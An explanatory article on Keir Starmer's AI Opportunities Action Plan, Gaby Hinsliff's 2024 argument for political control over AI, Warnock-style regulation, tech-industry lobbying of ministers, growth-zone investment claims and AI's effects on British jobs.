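# Gaby Hinsliff on Keir Starmer's pro-growth AI policy and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

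## Starmer's AI plan and the columnist

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* is a set of 50 recommendations for building, buying and using artificial intelligence in Britain. The technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote it for Keir Starmer's Labour government, which published it alongside its own response on 13 January 2025. Starmer made it the centre of his policy on AI. The state would help companies build data centres, bring AI into public services and back British firms, and it would hold off regulating until it understood the technology better.

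Gaby Hinsliff writes about British politics for the Guardian. She became political editor of the Observer in 2004 and held the post for five years. Penguin, which publishes her book *Half a Wife*, says she was the youngest political editor of a national newspaper. In September 2014 she moved from the Times to the Guardian, then the Observer's sister paper, a move covered in InPublishing's *Gaby Hinsliff to join Guardian as writer and columnist*. She wrote about AI in around March 2024, some months before Labour took office. No column of hers on the plan itself has turned up, so it would be a mistake to count her as for or against it.

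### How the plan came about

Labour won the general election in July 2024. On 26 July Peter Kyle, the new secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), appointed Clifford to write the plan. Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds speculative research. Ministers made an economic case for the plan from the start. In the UK government's announcement, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, they cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year, though the gains might come gradually.

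The terms of reference, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), limited Clifford's work to growth and adoption. Kyle's department wanted to know how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry and how the state and the wider economy could use more AI. Regulation appeared only in a list of "enablers" of adoption, alongside data and procurement. Officials also had to help Clifford identify and deal with any conflicts of interest, an obvious precaution when an entrepreneur advises on state support for the technology industry.

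Kyle expected the recommendations in September 2024. The government published them four months later, with its response to each. Starmer said the government would take forward all 50, which was nearly true. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), officials wrote "Agree" beside 47. They partly agreed to two: a licensable collection of British media for training AI, and a wider visa route for graduates of leading foreign universities. For the last, a reform of copyright law to make text and data mining easier, they noted only that a consultation had begun.

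The government's response also used "Agree" for a wide range of commitments. It answered several of the procurement proposals with a promise to "scope" options. It answered five of the seven recommendations on public data with "Agree. See above", referring to a promise to explore the matter. The response is better evidence of ministers' chosen direction than of their firm commitments.

### Foundations: compute, growth zones and data

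Clifford arranged the plan in three parts. Thirty recommendations concern the foundations of an AI industry, nineteen concern adoption, and one concerns home-grown AI companies.

The foundations begin with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Clifford expected private companies to own most of the compute Britain would need, in data centres at home and abroad. A small public share would still matter because the state could direct it to research and startups, and use it to keep critical services running if the market failed.

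The plan's best-known number applies only to this public share. Clifford recommended that the government expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and smaller firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. It then consisted of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government agreed, and promised as a first step a new supercomputing facility that would at least double the existing capacity. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published that July, gives the target as an increase from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 in 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. An exaFLOP here is a quintillion calculations a second.

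A twentyfold expansion of computing capacity by 2030 would need only about two and a half times the spending on chips if, as Clifford assumed in a footnote, a pound spent on AI chips would by then buy eight times as much computing power. In another footnote, Clifford assumed that the need for compute would keep growing fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold in five years, and he described the expansion as having to "run to stand still". The expansion would therefore give British researchers a usable national facility, able in Clifford's view to train several AI models a year, but it would not put the state level with the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

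AI Growth Zones were the main proposal for the private share. A company building a large data centre needs land, planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid, and in Britain the last two can take years. The government would speed up planning approval inside a zone and help with access to power. Clifford suggested former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, where energy capacity already exists, and hoped the investment would revive them. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first site. They planned a data centre there, starting at 100 megawatts and growing to 500, provided they could agree terms with a private partner.

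Ministers also set up an AI Energy Council, with members from both industries, to advise on where the electricity would come from. The UK government later explained in a policy paper how the zones would move up the queue for grid connections. One mechanism gives priority projects first claim to capacity that other projects give up, and another reserves capacity at a particular connection point until a zone is ready to use it.

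The National Data Library was the third large item. Data that current models have not been trained on is especially valuable to developers, and the British state holds a lot of it. Clifford wanted the library to quickly choose at least five public datasets, using criteria that included privacy and public trust, and open them to researchers and companies. For the most sensitive records, the government could look at synthetic data, artificial records that keep the useful patterns without exposing real people. He also wanted the state to plan what data it collects in future, using UK Biobank, the large health research database, as the model. Researchers and startups who came to Britain could then receive data and compute as one package.

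Neither the plan nor the response gave the library a budget. Ministers promised strong privacy safeguards and further details by summer 2025. That year's Spending Review provided over £100 million, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an update on the plan's first year.

The remaining foundations concern people and rules. Clifford called for tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, but conceded that nobody knew the size of the shortage because the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020. He saw Britain's light approach to regulation as an advantage and wanted to protect it. He proposed that every regulator report each year on how it had helped AI-driven growth. If that did not change regulators' behaviour, he wanted ministers to consider a central body with the power to license trials of AI products that "override sector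 regulations". He also backed the state's AI Safety Institute and asked the government to clarify early how it would regulate frontier models.

### Adoption and home-grown companies

Clifford complained that good uses of AI in the public sector stayed small and isolated. He proposed a routine called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials track what AI can do and match it to their hardest problems, test promising tools quickly and cheaply, and then spread the successful ones across organisations with central funding. In procurement, he wanted small sums for pilots to be easy to get, with controls added as spending rose. He also wanted technical specialists to be paid at least 75% of the private-sector rate. The plan's example was an NHS fund that had given £21 million to twelve imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts in England, for AI diagnostic tools.

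The evidence for the size of the benefits is thin. Clifford wrote that AI assistants could free up to 20% of an employee's time and that drafting with AI could cut the time needed to produce professional documents by 20 to 80%. Both figures rest on interviews with business leaders in August 2024. A marking tool reached 92% accuracy in a pilot on the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds. The largest number, an extra £400 billion for the economy by 2030, comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First. These estimates may be right, but they are a weak basis for forecasting national growth.

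The plan's only recommendation on home-grown AI is also its most ambitious. Clifford thought that by the end of the decade Britain might need its own companies at the frontier for the sake of its economy and security, and that the market would not fund a new challenger while the existing leaders were so far ahead. He therefore recommended that the government create a unit, UK Sovereign AI, to back "national champions". The Action Plan cites as precedents Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, both of which steered industry directly. The unit would invest in companies, find them sites and data, and help them recruit abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

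Clifford called this an asymmetric bet. He argued that if AI stalls, the country still has better infrastructure and more skilled people, but if it keeps advancing, a country without a stake will find others making the decisions. The argument is stronger for supercomputers and training than for buying into particular companies, which can fail and leave little behind. Ministers accepted the recommendation. In a written statement to Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle promised a team as agile as the Covid Vaccines Task Force. But direct investment, which Clifford put first on his list of what the unit should offer, is missing from the list in the government's response. The government later set aside up to £500 million for it.

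### The launch speech

Starmer launched the plan with the story of Deb Kelly, a prison officer whose doctors had used AI to locate the blood clot that caused a stroke. Much of what followed covered everyday services, such as lesson planning, missed hospital appointments and potholes. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) then put a choice to the country, "AI maker or AI taker", and predicted that Britain would be one of the great AI superpowers.

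The government promised industry faster planning permission and grid connections for data centres, a National Data Library, a "clear and trusted" copyright regime and safe access to NHS data for research. Public compute would grow twentyfold, which Starmer compared to trading in his father's old Ford Cortina for a Formula One McLaren. Clifford would join the prime minister's team in Downing Street to help carry out the plan, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would also advise the government.

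Starmer said, "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it". He praised the previous Conservative government for founding the AI Safety Institute and said that his own would build on it. But he criticised the Conservatives for attending to safety and leaving the rest to the market. He argued that a government should not be neutral about whose values shape AI or whether working people share in the gains. He nonetheless treated caution mainly as an obstacle. He said that public services too often missed a massive opportunity for fear of a small risk, and that being left behind was a far bigger risk.

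Starmer also announced £14 billion of new investment in data centres, with £12 billion from Vantage Data Centers and £2 billion from Nscale, a British company. The government put the number of jobs that would follow at 13,250, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Keir Starmer reveals action plan to mainline AI into the veins*. That total includes up to 1,000 jobs at a technology hub that Kyndryl, an IT services company, planned for Liverpool.

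Two days later, DSIT broke down the jobs figure in the UK government's *UK AI sector attracts £200 million a day in private investment*. Vantage accounted for 11,500 of the jobs, but over 10,000 of those were in construction, spread across a decade, and some of the investment still depended on planning permission and connection dates. Nscale's site at Loughton in Essex would need more than 750 people to build it and 250 to run it. Without the construction work, the three companies' plans come to roughly 2,750 jobs. Data centres typically cost a great deal to build and employ few people afterwards, but this is still a modest number of lasting jobs for £14 billion.

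### From Starmer to Burnham

In January 2026 the UK government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. Labour lost heavily in the local elections that May, and calls within the party for Starmer to go grew. On 22 June 2026 he announced his resignation outside 10 Downing Street and said he would remain until Labour had chosen a successor, as ABC News' *UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer announces resignation with 'good grace'* (2026) reported the same day.

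The party elected Andy Burnham, until recently the mayor of Greater Manchester, on 17 July, according to Xinhua's *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister* (2026). He took office on Monday 20 July, as ABC7 New York confirms in *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). In his first speech as prime minister he promised "a new economic model", reindustrialisation and stronger public control of essential services. A week earlier, Chatham House, the foreign-policy institute, had suggested in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) that he might have less to say about technology than Starmer did.

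## Hinsliff's case for political control over AI

Hinsliff set out her view in a Guardian column, *AI could be an extraordinary force for good. So why do our politicians still not have a plan?* She wrote it around the beginning of March 2024, when Labour was in opposition, and mainly criticised Rishi Sunak's government. Two details help to date the column. It takes up the phrase "silver bullet", which Sunak's deputy, Oliver Dowden, had used of AI and which appears in The Next Web's *For politicians, AI will bring salvation or damnation*, dated 1 March 2024. It also discusses *AI Needs You* by Verity Harding, a former political adviser, which came out that month, according to Library Journal's review.

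### Why politicians hold back

The column opens with self-driving taxis, which were then running in a few American cities but not in Britain. Hinsliff's first explanation for why British politicians said so little about such technology is that they want to promise better public services without raising taxes, and AI seems to let them do both. Dowden had just made that kind of offer in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*, which ranked large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. He hoped to improve services including healthcare, education and crime prevention, according to The Next Web. A minister who wants to make such promises has good reason to believe generous estimates of AI's savings and little reason to check them.

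Politicians hope AI will bring growth and fear that Britain will fall behind if it doesn't. Hinsliff thought this made them wary of challenging the industry. She cited Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that Sunak asked what AI would do to the labour market and tried to steer Musk towards a comforting answer about new jobs and better education. Musk told him that no one would need to work. It was an odd scene for a government that wanted to be seen leading on AI, because the prime minister was asking the owner of an AI company what the country should expect.

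Hinsliff also pointed out that technology firms hire political talent. Harding, for example, advised Nick Clegg when he was deputy prime minister and then became global head of policy at Google DeepMind; Clegg went to Meta. In a passage that the publisher reprints on its page for Harding's *AI Needs You*, Hinsliff called politics and technology "two incestuous worlds" and thought Harding knew them better than most. Presumably the worry is that government loses people who understand the industry, and that those who stay may hope to join it one day.

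As a result, Hinsliff argued, there had been no honest debate with the public about what AI is for and what people may lose because of it. She still thought politics could shape the outcome. She wrote that the story did not have to end in catastrophe, or in "angry mobs" turning on a technology elite that had gone too far, and that there was "still power in being human", but "only if we use it".

The argument about incentives is persuasive and applies whichever party is in office. The charge in the headline is easier to dispute, because Sunak's government had held the Bletchley summit and founded the AI Safety Institute, so it had a policy on the dangers of the most advanced models. The charge seems fair when applied to ordinary work, since that government had much less to say about taxi drivers, or about who would gain and lose as AI spread through such jobs.

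The points about tax, growth, recruitment and the missing debate are Hinsliff's own. The hopeful part of her case drew on Harding, who argues that democracies have steered powerful new technologies before. Hinsliff wrote that Harding "is right" that catastrophe is avoidable, which endorses the general conclusion of Harding's book but not necessarily every comparison in it.

### Harding's two precedents

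Harding thinks all technology is political, because politics and culture decide whose work gets funded and how a society receives and regulates an invention. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, she says she therefore studied the politics of past inventions more than their technical details. Her book covers the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the early internet. Hinsliff drew on the first two, citing John F. Kennedy's space programme and the principles the philosopher Mary Warnock set out for embryology.

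Kennedy's promise to put a man on the moon within the decade was a move in the Cold War, but Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, focused on the diplomacy that went with it. In 1967, two years before the first landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the UN Outer Space Treaty, which declared space exploration "the province of all mankind" and made astronauts envoys of humanity. Harding argued that Kennedy's goal had pushed governments to make policy for a technology that was still new. If rival superpowers could agree on principles then, she reasoned, people who call agreement on AI impossible today are too pessimistic.

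She acknowledged that the treaty's drafters did not foresee cheap, private spaceflight and offered no solution to orbital debris. Harding saw the treaty's modesty as a strength because it meant governments had a foundation before anyone reached the moon.

The gap she identified matters a great deal for AI, because the treaty worked when the states that signed it owned the rockets, whereas private companies own most of the important AI models. Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on Harding's book and two others, notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's AI Index. He also thinks Harding exaggerates in calling AI "a blank sheet for global norms". Ruth Aylett, reviewing the book in the Morning Star, wrote that only two big powers could reach space in the 1960s, both fairly stable, and that today's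 international order is more chaotic. The precedent shows that enemies can sign a useful treaty, but it is a weaker guide to what they could make companies do.

The first baby conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978, and public unease grew with the number of treatments. In 1982 the government asked Warnock to chair a committee on the social, ethical and legal questions. Her 1984 report proposed allowing scientists to experiment on human embryos under licence, but only for the first fourteen days after fertilisation. The committee chose that limit because the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears around then. Parliament legislated in 1990, and a new authority began to license clinics and laboratories.

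Harding thinks this case resembles AI more than her others do. People in the 1970s and 1980s also worried about corporate influence, an unknown future and what it means to be human. She credits Warnock with building a consensus among scientists and the public, and the government with acting on it, which gave later research a secure basis. She also thinks clear rules encouraged investment in British life sciences. This is a direct reply to the wary politicians Hinsliff describes, who assume that regulation and growth conflict. The argument would be stronger with evidence that the rules caused the investment, since an industry can also grow after regulation for other reasons.

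Harding's choice of cases also calls for some caution. In 2020 she planned to study four, including Europe's ban on genetically modified crops. The book leaves out the ban and covers the other three, all of which she presents as hopeful. The ban would have been a useful test of what happens when the public has a say and rejects a technology.

### Would Warnock's method work for AI?

In *AI Systems*, a Lords debate in January 2026, Baroness Harding of Winscombe (2026) asked ministers to consider an inquiry like Warnock's. She is a Conservative peer and not the author of *AI Needs You*. She said that the state's AI Security Institute studies what models do, and that somebody should also decide what they ought to do. She wanted philosophers, ethicists and social scientists to work that out before Parliament wrote it into law.

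Jurisdiction is a serious problem for the comparison. Neither this objection nor the replies below come from Hinsliff's column. A British fertility clinic has its doctors, patients and embryos in Britain, so the regulator can stop its work by taking away its licence if it breaks the rules. Most of the companies that build frontier AI are abroad, chiefly in the United States and China, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Britain can forbid the sale of a model to British customers, but it can't stop a company in California from training one. The effects of AI also cross borders. An embryo experiment in another country posed no physical danger to anyone in Britain, whereas criminals can use a foreign model to attack British computers.

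A House of Lords exchange on 16 June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illustrates Britain's position. Britain had been allowed to examine Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their release, but Washington could give the company orders. A minister said that the country was no bystander, since the AI Security Institute had been among a handful of bodies with early access to the models. Another speaker brought up the deadline of less than 90 minutes that President Trump had set Anthropic.

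Timing is also a problem, since Warnock's committee took two years and Parliament another six. People had already been discussing the committee's questions for at least a decade before it met, according to Graham's *Infertility*, a chapter of his biography of Warnock. The fourteen-day limit barely restricted scientists when Warnock proposed it because, as Baroness Harding pointed out, they could then keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days. A limit on AI would bind companies that are already spending heavily to get past it. Chesterman adds that lines were easier to draw around fertility treatment because it had the unusually clear purpose of giving people children. People use general-purpose AI models for almost anything.

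The best reply is that Britain can control much of what a model does in Britain without controlling where it is made. Hinsliff's opening example, self-driving taxis, illustrates this. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) reports that Starmer's government invited companies in May 2026 to apply to run them across the UK. Operators need this permission no matter where their software was written, and ministers can attach conditions to it. The same goes for a diagnostic tool in an NHS hospital or a marking tool in a state school. These uses are the most likely to affect the services and jobs that Hinsliff wrote about, and the comparison with a clinic's licence works fairly well for them.

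Access to the market can also give Britain some influence over foreign companies. In *Yes, AI can make our lives better. Here’s how*, Mason says that Starmer's government won its confrontation with Musk over the chatbot Grok by quietly raising the possibility that Apple and Google would suspend his products from their app stores. If this commentator's reading is right, the pressure worked through two other American companies. Such pressure would also do little about a model that people can download and run themselves.

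Ritchie makes a bolder version of the case in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. He wants Britain to enforce the promises companies have already made to identify and manage the risks of their models, test them before release and be open with the government about how they did so. He argues that having one regulator oversee the design of the underlying models could spare many businesses from separate rules on their use, and that it would give Britain more leverage abroad. Companies might comply, since they have already accepted the substance, but they might also release their best models late in Britain or not at all. A government counting on AI for growth would find that hard to tolerate, so Hinsliff's point about fear of falling behind applies to this proposal as much as to anything Sunak did.

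Warnock's committee had no power outside Britain, yet its fourteen-day rule became an international benchmark for embryo research because other countries found it clear and usable. A British inquiry into AI might have similar influence, but it would have to persuade the American and Chinese governments, which have far more at stake in AI than anyone had in embryo research in 1984.

So the comparison supports a narrower claim than Harding's. Britain could copy Warnock's inquiry almost unchanged and license many uses of AI, but it could license the making of frontier models, as it did embryo research, only when they are made in Britain. Hinsliff's conclusion mostly still holds, because she claimed only that politics could still shape the outcome.

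### Her later columns

Hinsliff has written about regulating technology again since Labour took office, but no column of hers on Labour's AI policy has been found. The closest is *Meta's smartglasses mean any child can be covertly filmed*, from July 2026. *Gaby Hinsliff*, a page of article summaries on journalist.net, outlines its argument. The glasses let a wearer film children unnoticed, and AI tools can turn stolen pictures into abusive images. Meta puts the responsibility on individual users, while some nurseries and schools have begun to restrict the glasses.

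She considered stronger privacy laws, clearer recording signals, manufacturer liability, and official approval before products that could cause social harm go on sale. Approval before sale is close to Warnock's licensing, and Britain could require it for foreign products sold there. According to the summary, she concluded that real safety depends on companies designing out the risks they can foresee. That puts more of the burden on companies than the 2024 column did, though a column about one gadget is limited evidence.

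A month earlier she had interviewed Beeban Kidron, a film director turned campaigner for children's safety online. Kidron wanted regulation as tough as that for tobacco and criticised politicians for deferring to Silicon Valley. Hinsliff had written something similar about deference in 2024, but the views in the interview are Kidron's. Hinsliff also criticised Starmer that spring for lacking clarity and conviction and for his handling of appointments. None of the 24 pieces that journalist.net lists from April to August 2026 is about his AI plan or the AI bill.

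## Growth and closeness to US technology firms

Starmer's ministers had the same reasons to welcome AI that Hinsliff had noticed among the Conservatives. They wanted economic growth, and they wanted better public services without raising taxes. By the autumn of 2024 they had also learned how little money the government had.

### The case for growth

The turning point seems to have been a cabinet meeting that November. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), which draws on dozens of interviews with officials, advisers and MPs, describes the meeting. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, introduced Hassabis, who told the cabinet that AI could raise growth and take over much of the civil service's administrative work. Simon Case, then the cabinet secretary, recalled that ministers had just realised how hard their jobs were and came to see AI as "the way out of this problem".

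In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, estimated that AI could save the public sector £37 billion a year. Kyle later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot", which Dunn calculated would be enough to cut government borrowing by a third. But the institute's method was weak. Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, point out that its researchers used ChatGPT to sort public-sector tasks and predict which ones AI could do, then calculated the savings like for like. Clifford himself had warned that ministers would find out whether the savings existed only by "ripping up" and rebuilding parts of the state.

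A government with weak growth and strict borrowing rules still had good reason to try. In *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, Critch and Luke are sceptical of the policy but accept that AI was relevant to most of Labour's aims, from growth to the efficiency savings that would keep spending within its fiscal rules. Their doubts are practical: Britain has about 3% of the world's computing capacity and unusually expensive electricity, and much of its public data is stuck in old IT systems. The firms that use AI most are in sectors that were already productive, mainly in London and the South-East.

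Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, argues in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (2026) that the gains from AI compound for firms that reorganise early, while latecomers settle into slower growth and depend on systems that others design and own. If Li is right, a cautious government can't wait and then catch up. But Li doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and Shearer and Davies draw the opposite lesson from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They think Britain could be a "fast follower", letting others pay for the expensive experiments and then finding cheaper ways to do what works.

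Kyle's view of the companies followed from the growth case. Early in his time as technology secretary, he said that government needed "a sense of humility" in dealing with firms such as Meta, Google and Microsoft. The Times reported his remarks in November 2024 under a headline about treating technology giants like nation states. A sensible argument for this approach is that Britain doesn't control the frontier models it wants to use, and the companies that do could take their data centres elsewhere. A Downing Street spokesperson told Dunn, "You can't seal your borders off". In the plan, Clifford urged Britain to become "the best state partner" to the builders of frontier AI. But governments usually ask for something in return when they negotiate with foreign states, and Labour's critics doubt that the government asked the companies for enough.

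### Deference and market power

In 2024, Hinsliff worried that the hope of growth makes politicians reluctant to challenge the industry. The November cabinet meeting fits her account well, although she was writing about Sunak's government. Some politicians' later careers also fit it. Sunak has since taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor, has joined OpenAI.

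Eleanor Shearer, of the think tank Common Wealth, and Matt Davies, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, criticise Labour directly. They wrote their essay in early 2025, soon after the plan came out, and it appeared online in June 2026. They argue that advanced models are expensive and only a few companies own enough computing power to train them, so startups depend on those companies for infrastructure and often for money. A British champion would face the same pressures and might be bought by an American company, as DeepMind was by Google in 2014. Shearer and Davies therefore think the plan would change where AI companies work but do little to change what they build or whom it benefits.

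They also object that the state is offering companies data, computing power and a chance to try out products in public services, which amounts to a subsidy if the public gets no rights in return. They would make support conditional on ownership stakes, shared datasets or openly released models. They cite as a warning Babylon Health, a company that offered the NHS savings from a medical chatbot and oversold what its AI could do.

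This criticism is stronger for some parts of the policy than others. The Sovereign AI fund now does part of what the critics wanted. By techUK's count, it has taken stakes in three companies and signed computing agreements with six more. The terms for data centres, which attract most of the foreign money, remain weak. *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget came with a covenant that "encourages" operators to lower electricity bills, create jobs and invest in local communities.

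Both sides agree on more than their language suggests. Neither Shearer and Davies nor the Tony Blair Institute expects Britain to compete at the frontier soon. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, said in January 2026 that Britain shouldn't try to outrun the US or China on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* Britain will therefore depend on American companies for some time, and the two sides disagree mainly about how hard to bargain with them.

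### Who meets ministers

The Guardian made the widest count of ministers' meetings, using records for the two years to October 2025. The blog post *A lobbying imbalance* (Black, 2026) quotes the results. Technology companies and their lobbyists attended at least 639 meetings, compared with 75 for groups campaigning for children's safety online. Google alone attended more than 100. Musk's company X attended only 13, but that was more than the children's charity NSPCC. The technology industry also had over three times the access of groups defending artists' copyright against AI developers.

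These totals depend on how the Guardian categorised organisations, and roughly the first eight months they cover were under Sunak. Counts for Labour alone show the same pattern. Using public data, Stacey and Milmo (2025) found in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* that Kyle met people from or close to the industry 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reports 161 meetings across government from July to December 2024. Ministers held 90 of them with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, senior officials held 47 with the same firms, and two lobby groups had 24 with ministers.

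DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last three months of 2024, more than any other company, according to official filings cited in UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025). Filings for early 2025 show that Kyle discussed the AI Opportunities Action Plan with Google's European head and regulation with Meta's chief lobbyist, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025).

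The filings are incomplete, however. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* revealed that Varun Chandra, a business adviser in Downing Street, privately met executives from six American companies between October 2024 and October 2025. He discussed AI and changes to regulation, and in one meeting offered to help an executive see the prime minister.

The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption looked specifically at data centres. Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings on the subject between July 2024 and June 2026, according to EuropeanPowell's *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026). EuropeanPowell advised on the research. The group's main complaint, in *Zoned Out* (2026), is that ministers pressed ahead with AI Growth Zones without consulting the public nationally.

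Ministers had a reasonable defence. In City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back*, Kyle said that meeting companies is "how you deliver value for the public". Baroness Jones, a Labour minister, called it unfair and unfounded to say the government listened only to big technology firms. A technology secretary who rarely met technology companies would be bad at the job, and a count of meetings doesn't show who persuaded whom. The industry's total also covers meetings on every subject, so the comparison on copyright doesn't show that ministers heard the companies' side of that dispute three times as often.

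Starmer (2026), though, openly acknowledged the industry's influence in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, telling his audience that Britain's approach had "in no small part been shaped by so many people in this room". He listed their requests, including simpler regulation, and said he had acted on them. He also rejected removing all guardrails, partly because wealth and power might end up in fewer hands. The companies clearly had influence, but it is much harder to tell how often it harmed the public.

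Burnham has sounded firmer, saying in September 2026 that governments must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). A month later his government announced a biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The credits go to the laboratory, not the Institute, but relying on companies' gifts gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with them.

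### What counted as delivery

The January 2026 figure of 38 actions met out of 50 came from the government's own assessment, although The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) describes it as the finding of an audit. Downing Street's data science team built the dashboard that displayed the figure.

The government counted an action as met when it had kept its own commitment for that action. Many of those commitments were only to scope or explore something, so some were easy to keep. The industry group techUK, which welcomed the plan, reported in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that progress was best on planning for compute, naming growth zones, training programmes and setting up new bodies. Ministers still had work to do on spreading successful pilots across the country, helping small firms use AI and settling regulatory uncertainty. techUK noted that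 these unfinished actions were among those closest to practical results. The law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *AI report card update* (2026) that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

Some of the results were real. AI assisted with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, according to the UK government. A useful tool for writing up meetings had reached only 1,000 officials, in 22 of the country's hundreds of councils. Public computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS between 2024 and 2025, and the Isambard-AI supercomputer, a project that predated the plan, came into service in July 2025.

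Li objects that the dashboard measures programmes and money, and that there is little evidence so far of a change in Britain's growth. We can therefore learn very little about growth from the 76% figure. The lack of evidence doesn't mean the plan has failed, because a year is a short time for a new technology to affect national output.

### Investment promised and investment made

UK ministers put the private investment pledged since January 2025 at £68 billion. They attributed £28.2 billion and more than 15,000 jobs to the five growth zones. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points out that these are mainly commitments and forecasts.

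The North East zone shows how such numbers can arise. The government said in September 2025 that the zone could attract up to £20 billion. After a freedom of information request from Spotlight on Corruption, DSIT explained that the figure was its estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region had also received planning permission six months before the zone existed, so their approval was not a result of the new status.

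Progress varies across the AI Growth Zones. South Oxfordshire, which includes the first zone, at Culham, granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. The cloud company Nebius, the South Wales zone's first announced commercial customer, has agreed to install equipment at a Vantage site in Newport. The Lanarkshire zone had secured £300 million by August 2026, less than 4% of the £8.2 billion announced for it in January, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026).

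Stargate UK has gone worse. OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale announced the data centre project in September 2025 and paused it in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) reports a Guardian investigation's finding that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement. Reporters had earlier found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go. The Guardian also questioned whether other announced sums were new money, and Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) summarises these findings as "phantom investments".

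Power is a large part of the problem. The Spectator put British industry's energy costs at four times those in the US, and Clifford told the magazine that energy was where he had seen the least progress. John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, promised faster grid connections in the October Budget, but Koopman (2026) reports in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects were also stalling in planning. Alexander mapped the sector and found that much existing capacity sits unused. Some of it may be unsuitable for AI, but the finding should make ministers warier of the industry's demand forecasts.

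The best evidence for the growth case is that British AI companies raised £6.0 billion in 2025, up from £3.3 billion in 2024, according to government figures. Investors were also investing heavily in AI elsewhere, so it is hard to say how much of the rise Starmer's policy caused.

Permanent jobs are as scarce in later projects as in those announced at the plan's launch. A proposed £10 billion campus in Northumberland would have 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. When asked how many of the 15,000 growth-zone jobs would be construction, permanent or indirect, the government said it had made no specific assumptions about the type or location of the indirect jobs.

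### AI and British jobs

In June 2025 Starmer told London Tech Week that it was time to "push past" fears about AI and jobs. He argued that AI would take over administrative work and leave people more time for the human parts of their jobs. The Next Web's *Starmer tells UK to ‘push past’ AI job fears* (2025) reports this alongside a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells AI models, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

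Researchers at King's College London later published a study of British employers, based on millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that firms whose staff did work highly exposed to AI cut total employment by 4.5% on average. Almost all of the cuts were in junior positions, which shrank by 5.8%. These firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. Advertisements for software engineers and data analysts fell most sharply, while those for some customer-facing jobs, such as sales representatives, rose slightly.

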